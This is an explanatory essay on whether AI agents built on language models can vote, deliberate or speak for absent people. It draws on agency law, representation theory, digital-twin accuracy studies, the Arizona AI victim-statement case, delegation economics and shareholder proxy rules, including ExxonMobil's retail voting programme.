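# Can an AI agent speak for an absent person? Proxy representation from stated preferences

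## What it means to speak for someone who is absent

Proxy representation by AI is the use of an AI agent to vote, argue or bargain for an absent person, based on a record of what that person has said they want. The agent is usually built around a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers have tried such agents on shareholder votes, in online deliberations and in a classroom legislature. Representing absent people is much older than AI. Shareholders send proxies to company meetings, towns send members to parliament and families speak for patients who cannot. Lawyers and political theorists have long argued about what representatives owe the people they represent.

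Suppose an investor has savings in a mutual fund, where a manager invests many people's money in company shares that carry votes. She generally supports climate proposals, but she works for an airline and makes an exception for aviation. Hundreds of shareholder proposals come to a vote each year, and she is not going to read them. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) describe such an investor, without naming her industry, and ask who should decide how the fund votes on her behalf. Usually the manager decides, knowing little about her. Some managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors direct how it votes their portion of the shares. When the fund company Vanguard piloted it, only 2% of eligible retail investors opted in, and those who do opt in generally choose from a few ready-made policies. These are unlikely to include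 one that supports climate proposals except in aviation. Fulay and colleagues propose an AI proxy that learns her stated preferences and votes for her.

### Principal, agent, proxy, fiduciary

The investor is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. A proxy is an agent with authority to vote or speak in the principal's place, or the document that gives that authority; the encyclopedia entry *Proxy* includes both senses. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person. All agents are fiduciaries, but some fiduciaries are not agents. In the example from CEBE's *Fiduciary*,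 a trustee who manages a fund for an infant owes the child loyalty but takes no orders from the child.

The difference is that the principal keeps control over the agent. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute for her. She can send new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret earlier ones as it reasonably understands she would wish when it acts. If she gave an instruction in March and the agent knows she changed her mind in May, it cannot use the March instruction to justify its actions. Lawyers developed these rules for people and companies, but an AI proxy does the same job, whether or not a court would treat the software, or the firm that runs it, as her agent.

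Sitkoff (2013) explains that an agency problem arises whenever an agent takes discretionary actions that the principal cannot fully observe, because the agent may favour its own interests. Limiting the agent's discretion is a poor remedy, since a principal can rarely spell out in advance what the agent should do. For example, the investor's exception for aviation doesn't clearly cover a climate proposal at a refinery that sells mostly jet fuel.

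### Delegate or trustee

A representative can act as a delegate, who carries out the principal's expressed preferences, or as a trustee, who follows their own understanding of the best course. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the choice between these roles has historically been the main concern of the theory of representation, and their demands are contradictory. Suppose an investor in a power company has said she supports climate proposals, and shareholders are voting on one so badly drafted that it would achieve nothing. A delegate would vote yes because of her stated preference, but a trustee may well vote no.

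The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774. Burke had just won one of the city's two seats in the House of Commons, and his fellow member had supported binding instructions from the voters. Burke rejected such instructions. He told the crowd that constituents' wishes ought to weigh heavily with a member, but "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

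Burke objected that instructions settle a question before anyone has debated it, and that the people who settle it may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. This objection applies well to company votes, since the investor gave her instruction before the proposal existed. Burke also argued that the member for Bristol must serve the whole country, because Parliament is the assembly of one nation, not a congress of ambassadors from rival interests. This argument applies poorly to company votes, because an investor who appoints a proxy for her own shares wants the proxy to represent her interests.

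Burke conceded that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to prevail. A good part of a shareholder vote is a matter of will. Only the investor can decide how much return she would give up for lower emissions. But whether this proposal would lower emissions is a matter of judgement, and a proxy that has read the papers may judge it better than she would. A yes-or-no vote depends on both her values and this forecast, so an AI proxy can hardly be a pure delegate, even if its designers want it to be.

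Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) still shapes the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin wanted theorists to preserve the paradox of representation rather than resolve it. Representatives must be free to act on their own understanding of people's interests, and the people must keep the power to authorise them and hold them to account. A representative who goes against the people's wishes owes them reasons, and they should judge the representative by those reasons. *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, similarly says that a representative should act in people's interest while staying responsive to their wishes, and should be neither an independent expert nor someone who only carries out instructions.

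Imitating an absent person can also fail to represent them. Pitkin imagined standing in at a financial conference for a colleague who is bad with numbers. The colleague himself would give up and probably choose badly, but reproducing that mistake would not represent him. Pitkin never properly explains how to identify the interests that would justify overriding a person's wishes. This gap is more worrying with a software proxy, because whoever builds it may end up deciding what those interests are.

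A similar pair of standards applies to decisions for people who cannot decide for themselves. Substituted judgement means deciding as the absent person would have decided, and best interests means deciding what is best for them, whatever they would have chosen. Medicine uses both for patients who have lost the capacity to choose, and USLegal's *Proxy Law and Legal Definition* shows that health care forms also use the words "principal" and "agent". The two pairs match only roughly, because a delegate needs an instruction, whereas substituted judgement is used when there is no instruction to follow. The decision-maker considers what the person said, did and valued, and infers what they would have said about something new. A proxy that votes on the refinery by working out what the investor would have done is exercising substituted judgement, even if its builders call it something else.

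### Stated and considered preferences

Substituted judgement leaves open which preferences a proxy should follow, because a person's stated and considered preferences can differ and both are in some sense theirs. Stated preferences are what the principal has said they want, in answers, votes, instructions or interviews. Considered preferences are what they would want after learning about the question and thinking or talking it through. Fulay and colleagues point out that an investor may vote one way in a hurry, another way after time to study, and yet another after a discussion with other shareholders.

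The airline exception shows how far they can diverge, because she could have stated it in the same words for different reasons. If she fears for her colleagues' jobs, she might on reflection support a proposal that only asks an airline to publish its fuel use, since that threatens no jobs. If she thinks airline climate plans are for show, she might oppose that proposal too.

Fulay and colleagues class AI proxies as delegates. They contrast them with "investor assemblies", groups of about 150 randomly chosen investors who would deliberate and write voting guidelines, and who act more like trustees. Yet they also hope that later models will predict how an investor would vote if she had far more time and knowledge. A proxy that did this would be doing most of a trustee's job, and its predictions would be much harder to check. A prediction of her actual vote can be compared with the vote she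 casts, but her considered preference may not exist until she has thought the matter through.

Thirty undergraduates in a Stanford class built AI agents to vote for them on shareholder proposals. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, an account by the course's instructor with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, reports that on many issues the participants did not know what they thought. One student asked his agent how it would vote on questions he had not yet answered. It replied that he wanted transparency without constraints, a principle he had never put into words but which turned out to be right. At other times, the participants felt as if they were letting the model think for them. People agree with the agent in both cases, so their agreement doesn't show whether itdescribed a view they already held or gave them a new one.

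### How a language model comes to stand in for a person

Conditioning means giving a language model a person's answers, interview or past decisions, in its prompt or by further training, so that it acts as that person would. Fulay and colleagues write the voting task as an estimate of

*P*(*y* = 1 | *x*, *p*),

the probability that a shareholder votes yes (*y* = 1) on proposal *p*, given *x*, the information about her preferences. If *x* goes into the prompt, every shareholder shares the same model and only *x* differs. Whatever is missing from *x* the model has to supply from its general picture of people.

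The simplest method is to put a profile of the person in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The builder pastes in the investor's age, job and survey answers, an instruction to answer as she would, and the proposal, and the model returns a vote. This doesn't change the model itself, so the profile must be included again next time. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reproduces such an instruction. The model is given the role of a "Digital Twin", the field's term for a model that imitates one individual, and the instruction is to use the person's answers "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy".

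A thin profile of an absent person leaves out much of what distinguishes her vote from other people's. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults and compared the results with the same people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes. Given only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4% of answers, while always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. A short self-portrait in the person's own words did no better (59.7%), but answers to other survey questions raised the figure to 69.3%. The participants themselves repeated only 79.5% of their answers when asked again two weeks later, so a perfect match was not a realistic target.

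More detail does not always help this much. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes an evaluation by Peng and colleagues in which a full profile scored 74.8% and one with just 14 demographic variables scored 74.6%. Random answers scored 62.9% on that test, compared with 35% on Park and colleagues' survey questions, so Peng and colleagues' test had less room to show a difference. Still, a proxy given a long file on the investor may not be using it.

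A second method builds a memory by interview. On Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for absent users, the agent interviews the user and writes what seems worth keeping into a free-text document. Low, Duys and colleagues, who built the site, let users read and edit this document at any time (*Habermolt*, 2026). When a new question opens, the agent checks whether the document covers the topic well enough. If so, it writes a short opinion in the user's name and ranks the group's candidate statements without needing the user to be present. The Stanford class did something similar by putting each student's interview answers word for word into the agent's prompt. On ten real proposals, the agents matched the votes students had cast a week earlier 62% of the time, where coin-flipping would give about 50%.

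An agent's memory of a person lacks anything the interviewer didn't ask about or the software didn't record. Park and colleagues held interviews of about two hours, yet the transcripts contained the answer to only about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four more. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 69.4% to 68.7%. Kinzinger and Hartmann, using data on 500 people from a German household panel, found that raw past answers worked better than a written summary for all three models they tried when they supplied the full set of information. These losses are small on average, but the missing line may be the one a particular decision depends on, such as the one about airlines.

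Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself. The builder collects questions and people's written replies, adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable, and then asks it a new question. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, using opinions and critiques from small groups of British participants who were trying to agree on a joint statement. Fulay and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned only on environmental and social votes may fail on other subjects. A more basic difficulty is that an investor who never votes has left no votes to train on. Park and colleagues reached 75.2% with a fine-tuned model, but they trained it on other participants' answers to the test questions. A fund could do the same only if enough of its investors had already voted on similar proposals. The investor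 also cannot edit the model's weights the way she could delete a line from a written profile.

### Failure without bad faith

Kinzinger and Hartmann call every digital twin lossy by design, because no set of inputs captures a whole person. A proxy can therefore misrepresent the investor even when nobody means her harm, and this can happen in three ways.

A proxy's record of someone's preferences can be wrong. For example, a shareholder might tell an interviewer that she backs climate proposals except in aviation, but the record omits the exception. The proxy then votes for a climate proposal at an airline, against her wishes. Comparing its votes with the record won't expose the error, because the two agree, so she has to check the record herself.

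The record can also lack an answer, as it does about the refinery. A human delegate might phone her to ask. A language model asked for a yes or no will normally give one, and if nothing in the record settles the matter, the answer comes from the model default, the view the model tends to express when it has no relevant information about the person. The ballot doesn't show whether a vote came from a default or an instruction. In one Habermolt deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had a substantial memory of their users. Low and colleagues treat such sameness as suggestive of the model's own leanings, but not as proof.

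Her view may also change after she records it. If she leaves the airline to become a teacher, the exception loses its point, even though the record was accurate when she made it. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. The Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it add a cruder safeguard, under which a shareholder's proxy lapses after three years unless it provides for a longer period. A model working from a stored file has no information about the new job until somebody updates the file. Even a correction from her can be ambiguous. Low and colleagues found that when a user rewrites an opinion, their platform cannot distinguish a misrepresentation from a change of heart, and they suggest asking the user to choose between "my agent got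 this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". Her answer would help show whether the votes the agent has already cast on that record are suspect or were right at the time.

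## Deciding whether to appoint a proxy and how much discretion to give

The investor can correct or dismiss her agent because she appointed it. Some AI systems speak for people who never appointed them, and a listener may not notice the difference.

### Authorised and unauthorised representation

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe a tool they built to bring missing views into political meetings. It adapts the empty chair that some therapists use to stand for an absent person. The tool transcribes a group's discussion as it happens and sends the transcript to the language model GPT-4o, which invents three people whose views are missing, each with a name, income, job, political leaning and life story. The group picks one, and the model writes, in the first person, what this character would dispute and what the group has overlooked. It can also draft a question for the character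 to put to an expert.

Fulay and Roy tried the tool with 19 undergraduates at a three-day assembly on how their university should meet its climate targets. The students had volunteered, so they were already keen on sustainability, and the assembly included no staff or faculty. Groups of four or five spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts, then half an hour using the tool.

The students liked the tool. On what appears to be a seven-point scale, they gave it 6.16 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.42 for the questions it wrote, which some found too general. The groups dropped most of those questions, but two groups decided to ask the panel about small businesses after reading personas who owned one. One student said that Tony, an invented business owner, did care about climate change but couldn't afford to. The students' self-reported empathy towards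 people with other views on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11. The tool may not have caused this increase, because the students had also been talking to each other all day and there was no comparison group.

However useful it was, the tool did not strictly represent anyone, because personas such as Tony are not real people. Fulay and Roy never asked real business owners or university staff about the personas, which they list as a limitation. Asking would have shown whether the personas were plausible, but it would not have made them proxies. No business owner had chosen the tool or told it anything, and none could correct or withdraw it. The tool also cannot be judged on fidelity, meaning how closely a proxy's words match what its principal would have said, because it had no principal. One student worried that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting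 them. Fulay and Roy take this risk seriously and advise presenting the tool as a way to start discussions, not as the embodiment of a person or community. Used that way, it is more like a checklist than a delegate, so its lack of authority does little harm.

These decisions are harder when the absent person is real. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke words she had written. According to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), the likeness first introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It then told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could probably have been friends, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness. The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and called the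 forgiveness genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the maximum available and a year and a half more than prosecutors had requested.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales and her brother were close and because it was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. The judges replied that the video came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister" and that "it erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief about what he would have said and his own voice. The video opened with a disclosure, but its script also called it a true representation of Pelkey, and the judges wrote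 that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

The court was protecting Horcasitas's right to a fair sentencing, not Pelkey's right to choose his own spokesman, so the ruling doesn't settle what a valid AI proxy would need. But the distance it describes matters for any proxy. Wales said in Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026) that she is prepared to read the same script aloud at the resentencing. A judge who hears her will know that the script is a sister's belief about her brother, and can weigh it as such. After the video, Lang said "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", as though Pelkey himself had spoken. But Lang still knew who was behind the script. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes him telling the family that they let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it".

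Wales may well have represented her brother's views accurately. Lang said the family had demanded the maximum sentence, but the script did not, which suggests that she was trying to convey his view rather than her own. The script was still a guess by someone Pelkey had not appointed. The investor bears some of the responsibility if her proxy votes wrongly, because she chose it and could have checked its record, but Pelkey had no chance to do either.

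Some people cannot appoint a proxy, so the authority to speak for them has to come from somewhere else. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest that AI proxies could speak for children, animals and future generations, and they note that UN conventions already call for the representation of children in legal proceedings. A court that appoints a representative for a child can also dismiss that person and set their duties. An AI proxy for future generations would need a body with similar powers, because otherwise whoever writes the prompt would decide which wishes to attribute to them.

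### When an agent costs less than a rule

Even if the investor is free to appoint a proxy, she needs a reason to, because she could instead leave a fixed instruction, such as "always vote for climate proposals", which leaves no room for a proxy's own preferences. Economists have studied this choice since Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis of 1978. In Holmström's model, as *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) summarises it, the principal picks a set of permitted actions, and an agent who knows more about the situation but has its own preferences chooses from that set. In many such models, including *Random Cap* (2026), the principal can influence the agent only by limiting its options, not by paying it, which suits software because it does not work for money.

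A common way to score the outcome is squared loss. Let θ be the action the principal would want if she knew everything about the case, and let *a* be the action the agent or instruction produces. Her loss is (*a* − θ)², so a two-point miss produces four times the loss of a one-point miss. For example, a fund might ask its investors what yearly cut in emissions to demand from each company. One investor would want 7% from a power company and 3% from an airline, and she holds equal numbers of each. Across her holdings, θ averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

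If she leaves a single number *r* as a fixed instruction, her expected loss is

E[(*r* − θ)²] = σ² + (*r* − μ)²,

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance of what she would want across cases. Her best choice is *r* = μ, which still costs her σ². In the example she writes down 5, misses by 2 every time and loses 4.

An agent looks at each case and chooses *a* = θ + *b* + ε. Here *b* is its bias, the amount by which it overshoots on average, and ε is an error with mean zero and variance *s*². Her expected loss is now

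E[(*b* + ε)²] = *b*² + *s*²,

because the cross term, 2*b*E[ε], is zero. She should appoint the agent if *b*² + *s*² is less than σ². An agent with a bias of 1 and an error deviation of 1.5 costs 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, which beats the fixed instruction's 4. If the bias is 1.5, the agent costs 4.5, and she should keep the instruction even though the agent looks at every company separately. With errors of this size, the break-even bias is about 1.3.

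Whether an agent does better than a fixed instruction depends as much on how the investor's wishes vary as on the agent. If her wishes varied with a standard deviation of only 1, the fixed instruction would have a loss of 1, and the agent that was worth appointing with a loss of 3.25 would do worse. So an investor who would support every climate proposal at every company should just leave an instruction. This investor has a reason to appoint an agent because she makes exceptions, like the one for aviation.

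She can also appoint the agent and limit its discretion. Suppose it has a bias of 1 and makes no other errors, so that it demands 8% from power companies and 4% from airlines, and her loss is 1 each time. If she forbids it to demand more than 7%, it demands 7% from power companies, exactly what she wants, and still 4% from airlines, so her average loss falls to 0.5. With only two kinds of company she could write down both numbers instead, but a ceiling is still easy to state when there are hundreds of kinds and she can't list a number for each. Holmström worked out when the best set of permitted choices is a single interval, and showed that the agent's discretion should grow as its preferences come closer to the principal's.

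A ceiling is harder to set if the principal doesn't know how biased the agent is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows only that the bias is upward and below some limit. Her best rule is to assume the bias is at the limit, which also protects her against any smaller bias.

Alternatively, she could make the decision herself and ask the agent only for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to hand over control unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. A biased adviser has a reason to slant its advice, and a principal who knows this discounts it, so some of the adviser's information goes unused. An agent in control uses everything it knows, but its bias also affects the decision. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, except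 when the conflict is extreme.

A principal who can overrule her proxy may still have little control over its decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An investor who can overrule her proxy but never looks at its votes has only formal authority. In their model, giving an agent more real authority increases the agent's initiative but reduces the principal's control.

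### Where an AI proxy departs from the model

These results about advice, vetoes and initiative assume an agent that acts strategically. A human adviser may slant a report to get a preferred result, or stop doing research if the boss keeps overruling the adviser. A language model can lean one way without doing either. Relying on advice and vetoes may therefore do less harm with an AI proxy than Dessein's result suggests, and the main drawback of keeping control would be the investor's time. If the burden of deciding a case properly herself exceeds 3.25 in the same units, she should leave it to the better of the two agents above. She might still keep the few votes where a mistake would hurt most.

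Holmström's agent also observes θ exactly, and the only problem is that its preferences differ from the principal's. An AI proxy may have read the whole proposal and still know little about what the investor wants, so errors about her preferences (*s*²) can matter as much as bias (*b*²). A ceiling does little to reduce these errors, and the proxy needs a better record of what she wants.

The principal may also not know the direction of the bias. *Delegation without Priors* assumes that she does, but a model's default may be too high on one subject and too low on another. An agent that overshoots by 1.5 at power companies and undershoots by 1.5 at airlines has an average bias of zero, but her loss is still 2.25, and a single ceiling cannot correct both errors.

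On the other hand, she can change an AI proxy's bias more easily than an employee's. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) models a principal who can pay to partly shift an agent's tastes but cannot rewrite its objective. Similarly, an investor who edits the profile in her agent's prompt can move its votes closer to her own, but the underlying model keeps its defaults, and the provider may replace that model.

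The squared loss suits emissions targets better than it suits most ballots, because a yes-or-no vote is either right or wrong. For these votes, the test is whether the agent gets fewer wrong than a fixed instruction would. Suppose an investor would support 70% of proposals if she studied them all. An instruction to always vote yes would be wrong on 30% of them, while an agent that was right 62% of the time, like the Stanford students', would be wrong on 38%. Only someone whose votes split more evenly than 62 to 38 would gain from appointing that agent. This test is crude because it counts every vote equally. An agent that got more votes wrong than the fixed instruction could still be worth appointing if it got the airline votes right.

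The model also has only one principal. If 10,000 investors use proxies whose errors are independent, those errors nearly cancel when the fund adds up the votes, but a bias that all the proxies share remains. A bias of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1 are equally harmful for one investor, but the bias is far worse for the group.

Finally, the model assumes that θ exists, meaning that there is already something the principal would want in each case and the agent only has to find it. But the Stanford students often did not know what they thought. In politics, this assumption is one of the main things that supporters and critics of AI proxies disagree about.

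### Political proxies

Voters give their representatives very little information, mostly by choosing every few years between candidates who each hold many positions. Schneier and Sanders think AI proxies could convey much more. Most ballot measures allow only a yes or a no, so a popular idea can fail over its wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again. A proxy with access to a voter's record could help her through a ballot with hundreds of items, asking her only where her position was unclear. In their most radical scenario, millions of proxies debate and vote in a single legislature.

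Schneier and Sanders's most optimistic argument is that equal access to proxies could give more say to less affluent people, who tend to vote less, and to minorities spread across many districts, who can be left permanently without a representative. But they say the scheme fails if the proxy misunderstands the voter, favours the company that built it or is hacked. They suggest that the proxy guess the voter's answers to new questions and check the guesses with her, so that both learn how often it needs to ask.

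Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that current models can do this reliably, but set that doubt aside and ask whether proxies that worked well would be good for democracy. They concede that politicians often represent voters badly and that the experiment is worth running. But they object that democracy has purposes that accurate prediction doesn't serve, such as participation. On a view with roots in Aristotle, taking part in political life is part of living well, and "one cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent". This objection applies even to a perfect proxy, which in the delegation model has *b* = 0 and *s* = 0 and causes its principal no loss.

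Another purpose is conciliation, which means giving people who lose a vote a reason to accept the result. A majority vote does this because everyone can see how it works. Lazar and Manuali think that losers would have less reason to accept a decision made through AI agents. They also doubt that proxies would think as differently from one another as citizens do. Such diversity helps a large electorate choose well. They add that a proxy working from an old survey gives its principal no chance to change her mind by meeting her opponents. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to improve public debate instead.

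Schneier and Sanders share part of this worry. They write that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and could lose their own convictions if they start to believe an AI's version of their preferences. They are partly concerned about results, since citizens who have forgotten how to practice democracy may end up with worse decisions in the long run. Lazar and Manuali's point about civic virtue, by contrast, would hold even if the decisions were excellent.

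One reply is that a proxy can only displace participation that would otherwise have happened. As Schneier and Sanders observe, most citizens have no idea what cases their county courthouse is hearing, and people don't develop civic virtue from ballot items they would have left blank. This is a good defence of proxies for obscure questions but a weaker one for major questions, because a voter who is happy with her proxy's decisions on sewer bonds may let it choose her senator too. Neither side has evidence on how many voters would do this.

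The conciliation objection can also be partly answered. If proxies only cast ballots, officials can still count the votes in public. The losers cannot inspect how each proxy arrived at its vote, but they cannot inspect a human voter's reasoning either. Unlike a ballot a citizen casts herself, though, a proxy's ballot counts only because she appointed the proxy. Losers could fairly ask whether millions of voters really chose their proxies or just never switched off a default setting. An election run through proxies would therefore need a clear record of those appointments, and voters would probably have to renew them from time to time.

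These objections are much weaker for company votes. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that democratic values matter far more when the state uses its coercive power than when people choose conversational norms for a chatbot. A shareholder vote can affect many people, but few would think an investor a worse citizen for letting someone else cast her ballots. Most investors already leave them to a fund manager. Her decision depends mainly on whether the proxy would follow her wishes more closely than the manager or a fixed instruction does.

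## Writing down the proxy's authority

Once the investor decides to appoint an agent, she has to set out what it may do. Companies send their shareholders a document for this purpose before every annual meeting, so American securities regulators have been refining it since the 1940s. It gives the proxy a little discretion and is valid only for a short time. The US House of Representatives used a much stricter form during the pandemic, and the oil company ExxonMobil now offers its shareholders a much looser one.

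### The proxy card

Most shareholders never attend an annual meeting. The company sends them a proxy statement, which describes the matters up for a vote, and a proxy card. By signing the card, a shareholder authorises the board's chosen representatives to vote on her behalf. The board therefore drafts the document that gives its representatives other people's votes, and it usually cares how those votes are cast. Rule 14a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of American share markets, limits how far a board can exploit that position.

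Suppose the investor also owns shares in a refining company directly, and the company sends her a proxy card. Under the rule (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025), the card must state in bold type whether the board is asking for her vote. It must list each matter separately, "clearly and impartially", and for most matters it must give her boxes to approve, disapprove or abstain. Otherwise a board could tie an unpopular measure to a popular one, or send out a card that only allowed a yes vote. For elections of directors, the card must let her withhold her vote from any nominee.

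If a shareholder signs the card without marking any votes, the rule lets the board's proxies vote it for her, but only if the card states in bold type how they will vote, so she can find out before signing. An unsigned card gives no authority, according to the law firm Tucker Ellis. The default for blank cards tends to favor the board. In its 2026 proxy statement, ExxonMobil told shareholders that it would vote signed but unmarked cards for its own nominees and as the board recommended on everything else. A language model also fills in missing preferences, using its model default, but nobody discloses that default in advance, and the model's builder may not know what it is.

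A card must also cover matters that come up after the company prints it. Absent shareholders would have no say on anything new if the proxies could vote only on listed matters. But if the proxies could vote on every unlisted matter, a board could leave a proposal it disliked off the card and then vote those shareholders' shares against it. The rule separates these cases by date. At an annual meeting, the proxies have discretion over a matter if the company had no notice of it 45 days before the anniversary of the previous year's mailing and warned shareholders that the proxies could have this discretion. For a company that mailed its materials on 8 April last year, the cut-off is 22 February, unless its bylaws set another date.

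If the company did hear about the proposal in time, its proxies keep their discretion only when the proxy statement describes the matter and how they intend to vote. Even then, they lose it if the proposal's backer formally commits to canvassing enough shareholders to pass it, and does so. The SEC rewrote this part of the rule in its *Amendments To Rules On Shareholder Proposals* (1998) to give companies "clearer ground rules". The proxies also have discretion over routine matters, such as approving minutes or replacing a nominee who cannot serve.

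A board that collects cards could discard the ones marked "against" without telling anyone. The rule therefore requires a promise, on the card or in the proxy statement, that the proxies will vote the shares and follow any choice the shareholder has marked. The company may attach reasonable conditions to the promise if it states them.

The card's authority also expires quickly. A proxy may cover only one meeting, and no annual meeting after the next one. It may not cover actions that the proxy statement did not propose, apart from the discretionary matters above. Nobody may send an investor a card unless she already has the proxy statement or receives it at the same time. An investor who signed away several years of votes would be deciding on proposals that nobody had yet written, and the board that held her votes would have less reason to explain itself to her.

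### Exact instructions in the House of Representatives

The House of Representatives let absent members vote by proxy from 2020 to 2023 but gave the proxies no discretion. Under the *Remote Voting by Proxy Regulations Pursuant to House Resolution 965* (Congressional Record, 2020), an absent member appointed a colleague in a signed letter, which the House clerk published online. Before each vote, the colleague needed the member's written instruction (yes, no or present) on the exact text being voted on, and had to follow it.

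If the text changed after the instruction arrived, the colleague could not vote until a new instruction came. Even a motion identical to an earlier one needed a fresh instruction. A summary by the House Rules Committee Democrats stressed that "this is not a general proxy". If the member was unable to send the instruction, an aide could, but the member then had to confirm it by telephone. A member who voted in the chamber automatically revoked the proxy. The scheme applied only in an emergency. According to LegBranch's *ICYMI*, the Speaker had to trigger it, and it needed reaffirming every 45 days.

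A proxy of this kind cannot misjudge what the member wants, because it only follows her instruction. Burke's complaint about instructions that come before the debate also has little force here, since a member could follow the debate from home and send the instruction at the end. But the member has to follow every vote. Members of Congress still did that work while absent from the chamber. It is their job, and they had staff to help and 24 hours' notice of votes on the final passage of bills. An investor who faces hundreds of proposals and isn't going to read them would gain almost nothing from such a proxy, because she would still have to read them all to instruct it.

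The rule about changed text is still worth keeping. Software can instantly compare two versions of a proposal and catch a small amendment that a human proxy might miss. If the company changes the wording after the investor has approved a vote, her agent can easily check with her again.

### ExxonMobil's standing instructions

ExxonMobil's retail voting programme requires far less of the absent person. In a letter to the SEC dated 15 September 2025, the company reported that retail investors (individuals who hold shares for themselves) held nearly 40% of its shares at its latest annual meeting but voted only a quarter of that holding. Among those who voted over the previous five years, about 90% had supported every board recommendation. The letter is an exhibit to the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) of the City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System, a Florida pension fund that is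 suing to stop the programme.

Shareholders who join give the company a standing instruction that applies to future votes until they withdraw it. They can have the company vote their shares as the board recommends either on all matters or on all except contested director elections and any acquisition, merger or divestiture that needs shareholders' approval. Neither option lets them oppose the board or follow anyone else's advice.

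The SEC's staff replied on the same day that they would not recommend enforcement action under the two provisions of Rule 14a-4 that limit a proxy to the next annual meeting and to a single meeting. They relied on several promises in the company's letter. Joining would be voluntary and free for retail investors, and closed to professional advisers who vote clients' shares. Members would get a reminder every year, outside the voting season, that they could leave. They would still receive all the proxy materials and could override the instruction on any proposal by voting themselves. The company would also describe the programme on its website and in its proxy statements. The staff added that their reply "does not express any legal conclusion" (Arnold & Porter, *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program*, 2025), so a court can still find that the programme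 breaks the rule.

The company casts its members' votes on the day it files the proxy statement, before distributing the statement to shareholders. A member who leaves after that day stops the automatic votes at later meetings, but she must also vote herself to override the one already cast for the coming meeting.

ExxonMobil's lawyers argued that a member who gets a reminder or a set of proxy materials and does nothing has chosen to renew the instruction. On this view, the programme is a series of one-meeting proxies. They also pointed out that the SEC adopted the annual-meeting limit in 1948 to stop companies soliciting proxies before "material information" was available. Members of the programme have that information before the meeting and can act on it.

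Within weeks, two shareholder groups asked the SEC to withdraw the letter, according to As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025). The pension fund sued on 14 October. In its complaint, the fund calls the programme a "blank check". In reply to the renewal argument, its lawyers write that shareholders can cancel any proxy, so being able to cancel does not make a forbidden proxy lawful. The rule requires management to get active consent each time, whereas the programme relies on "inertia". A second suit, which BFA Law (2025) has published, followed on 1 December.

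The pension fund seems to have the better case on the wording of the rule. The ban on authority over more than one meeting has no exception for proxies that are easy to cancel, and if silence counted as renewal, almost any perpetual proxy would pass. The company has a better argument from the rule's purpose, but that argument treats a chance to read the materials as a decision made after reading them. No court has settled the question. By late August 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey had sent the pension fund's case to Texas. Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas* reports that the case was moved because its connection to New Jersey was too weak.

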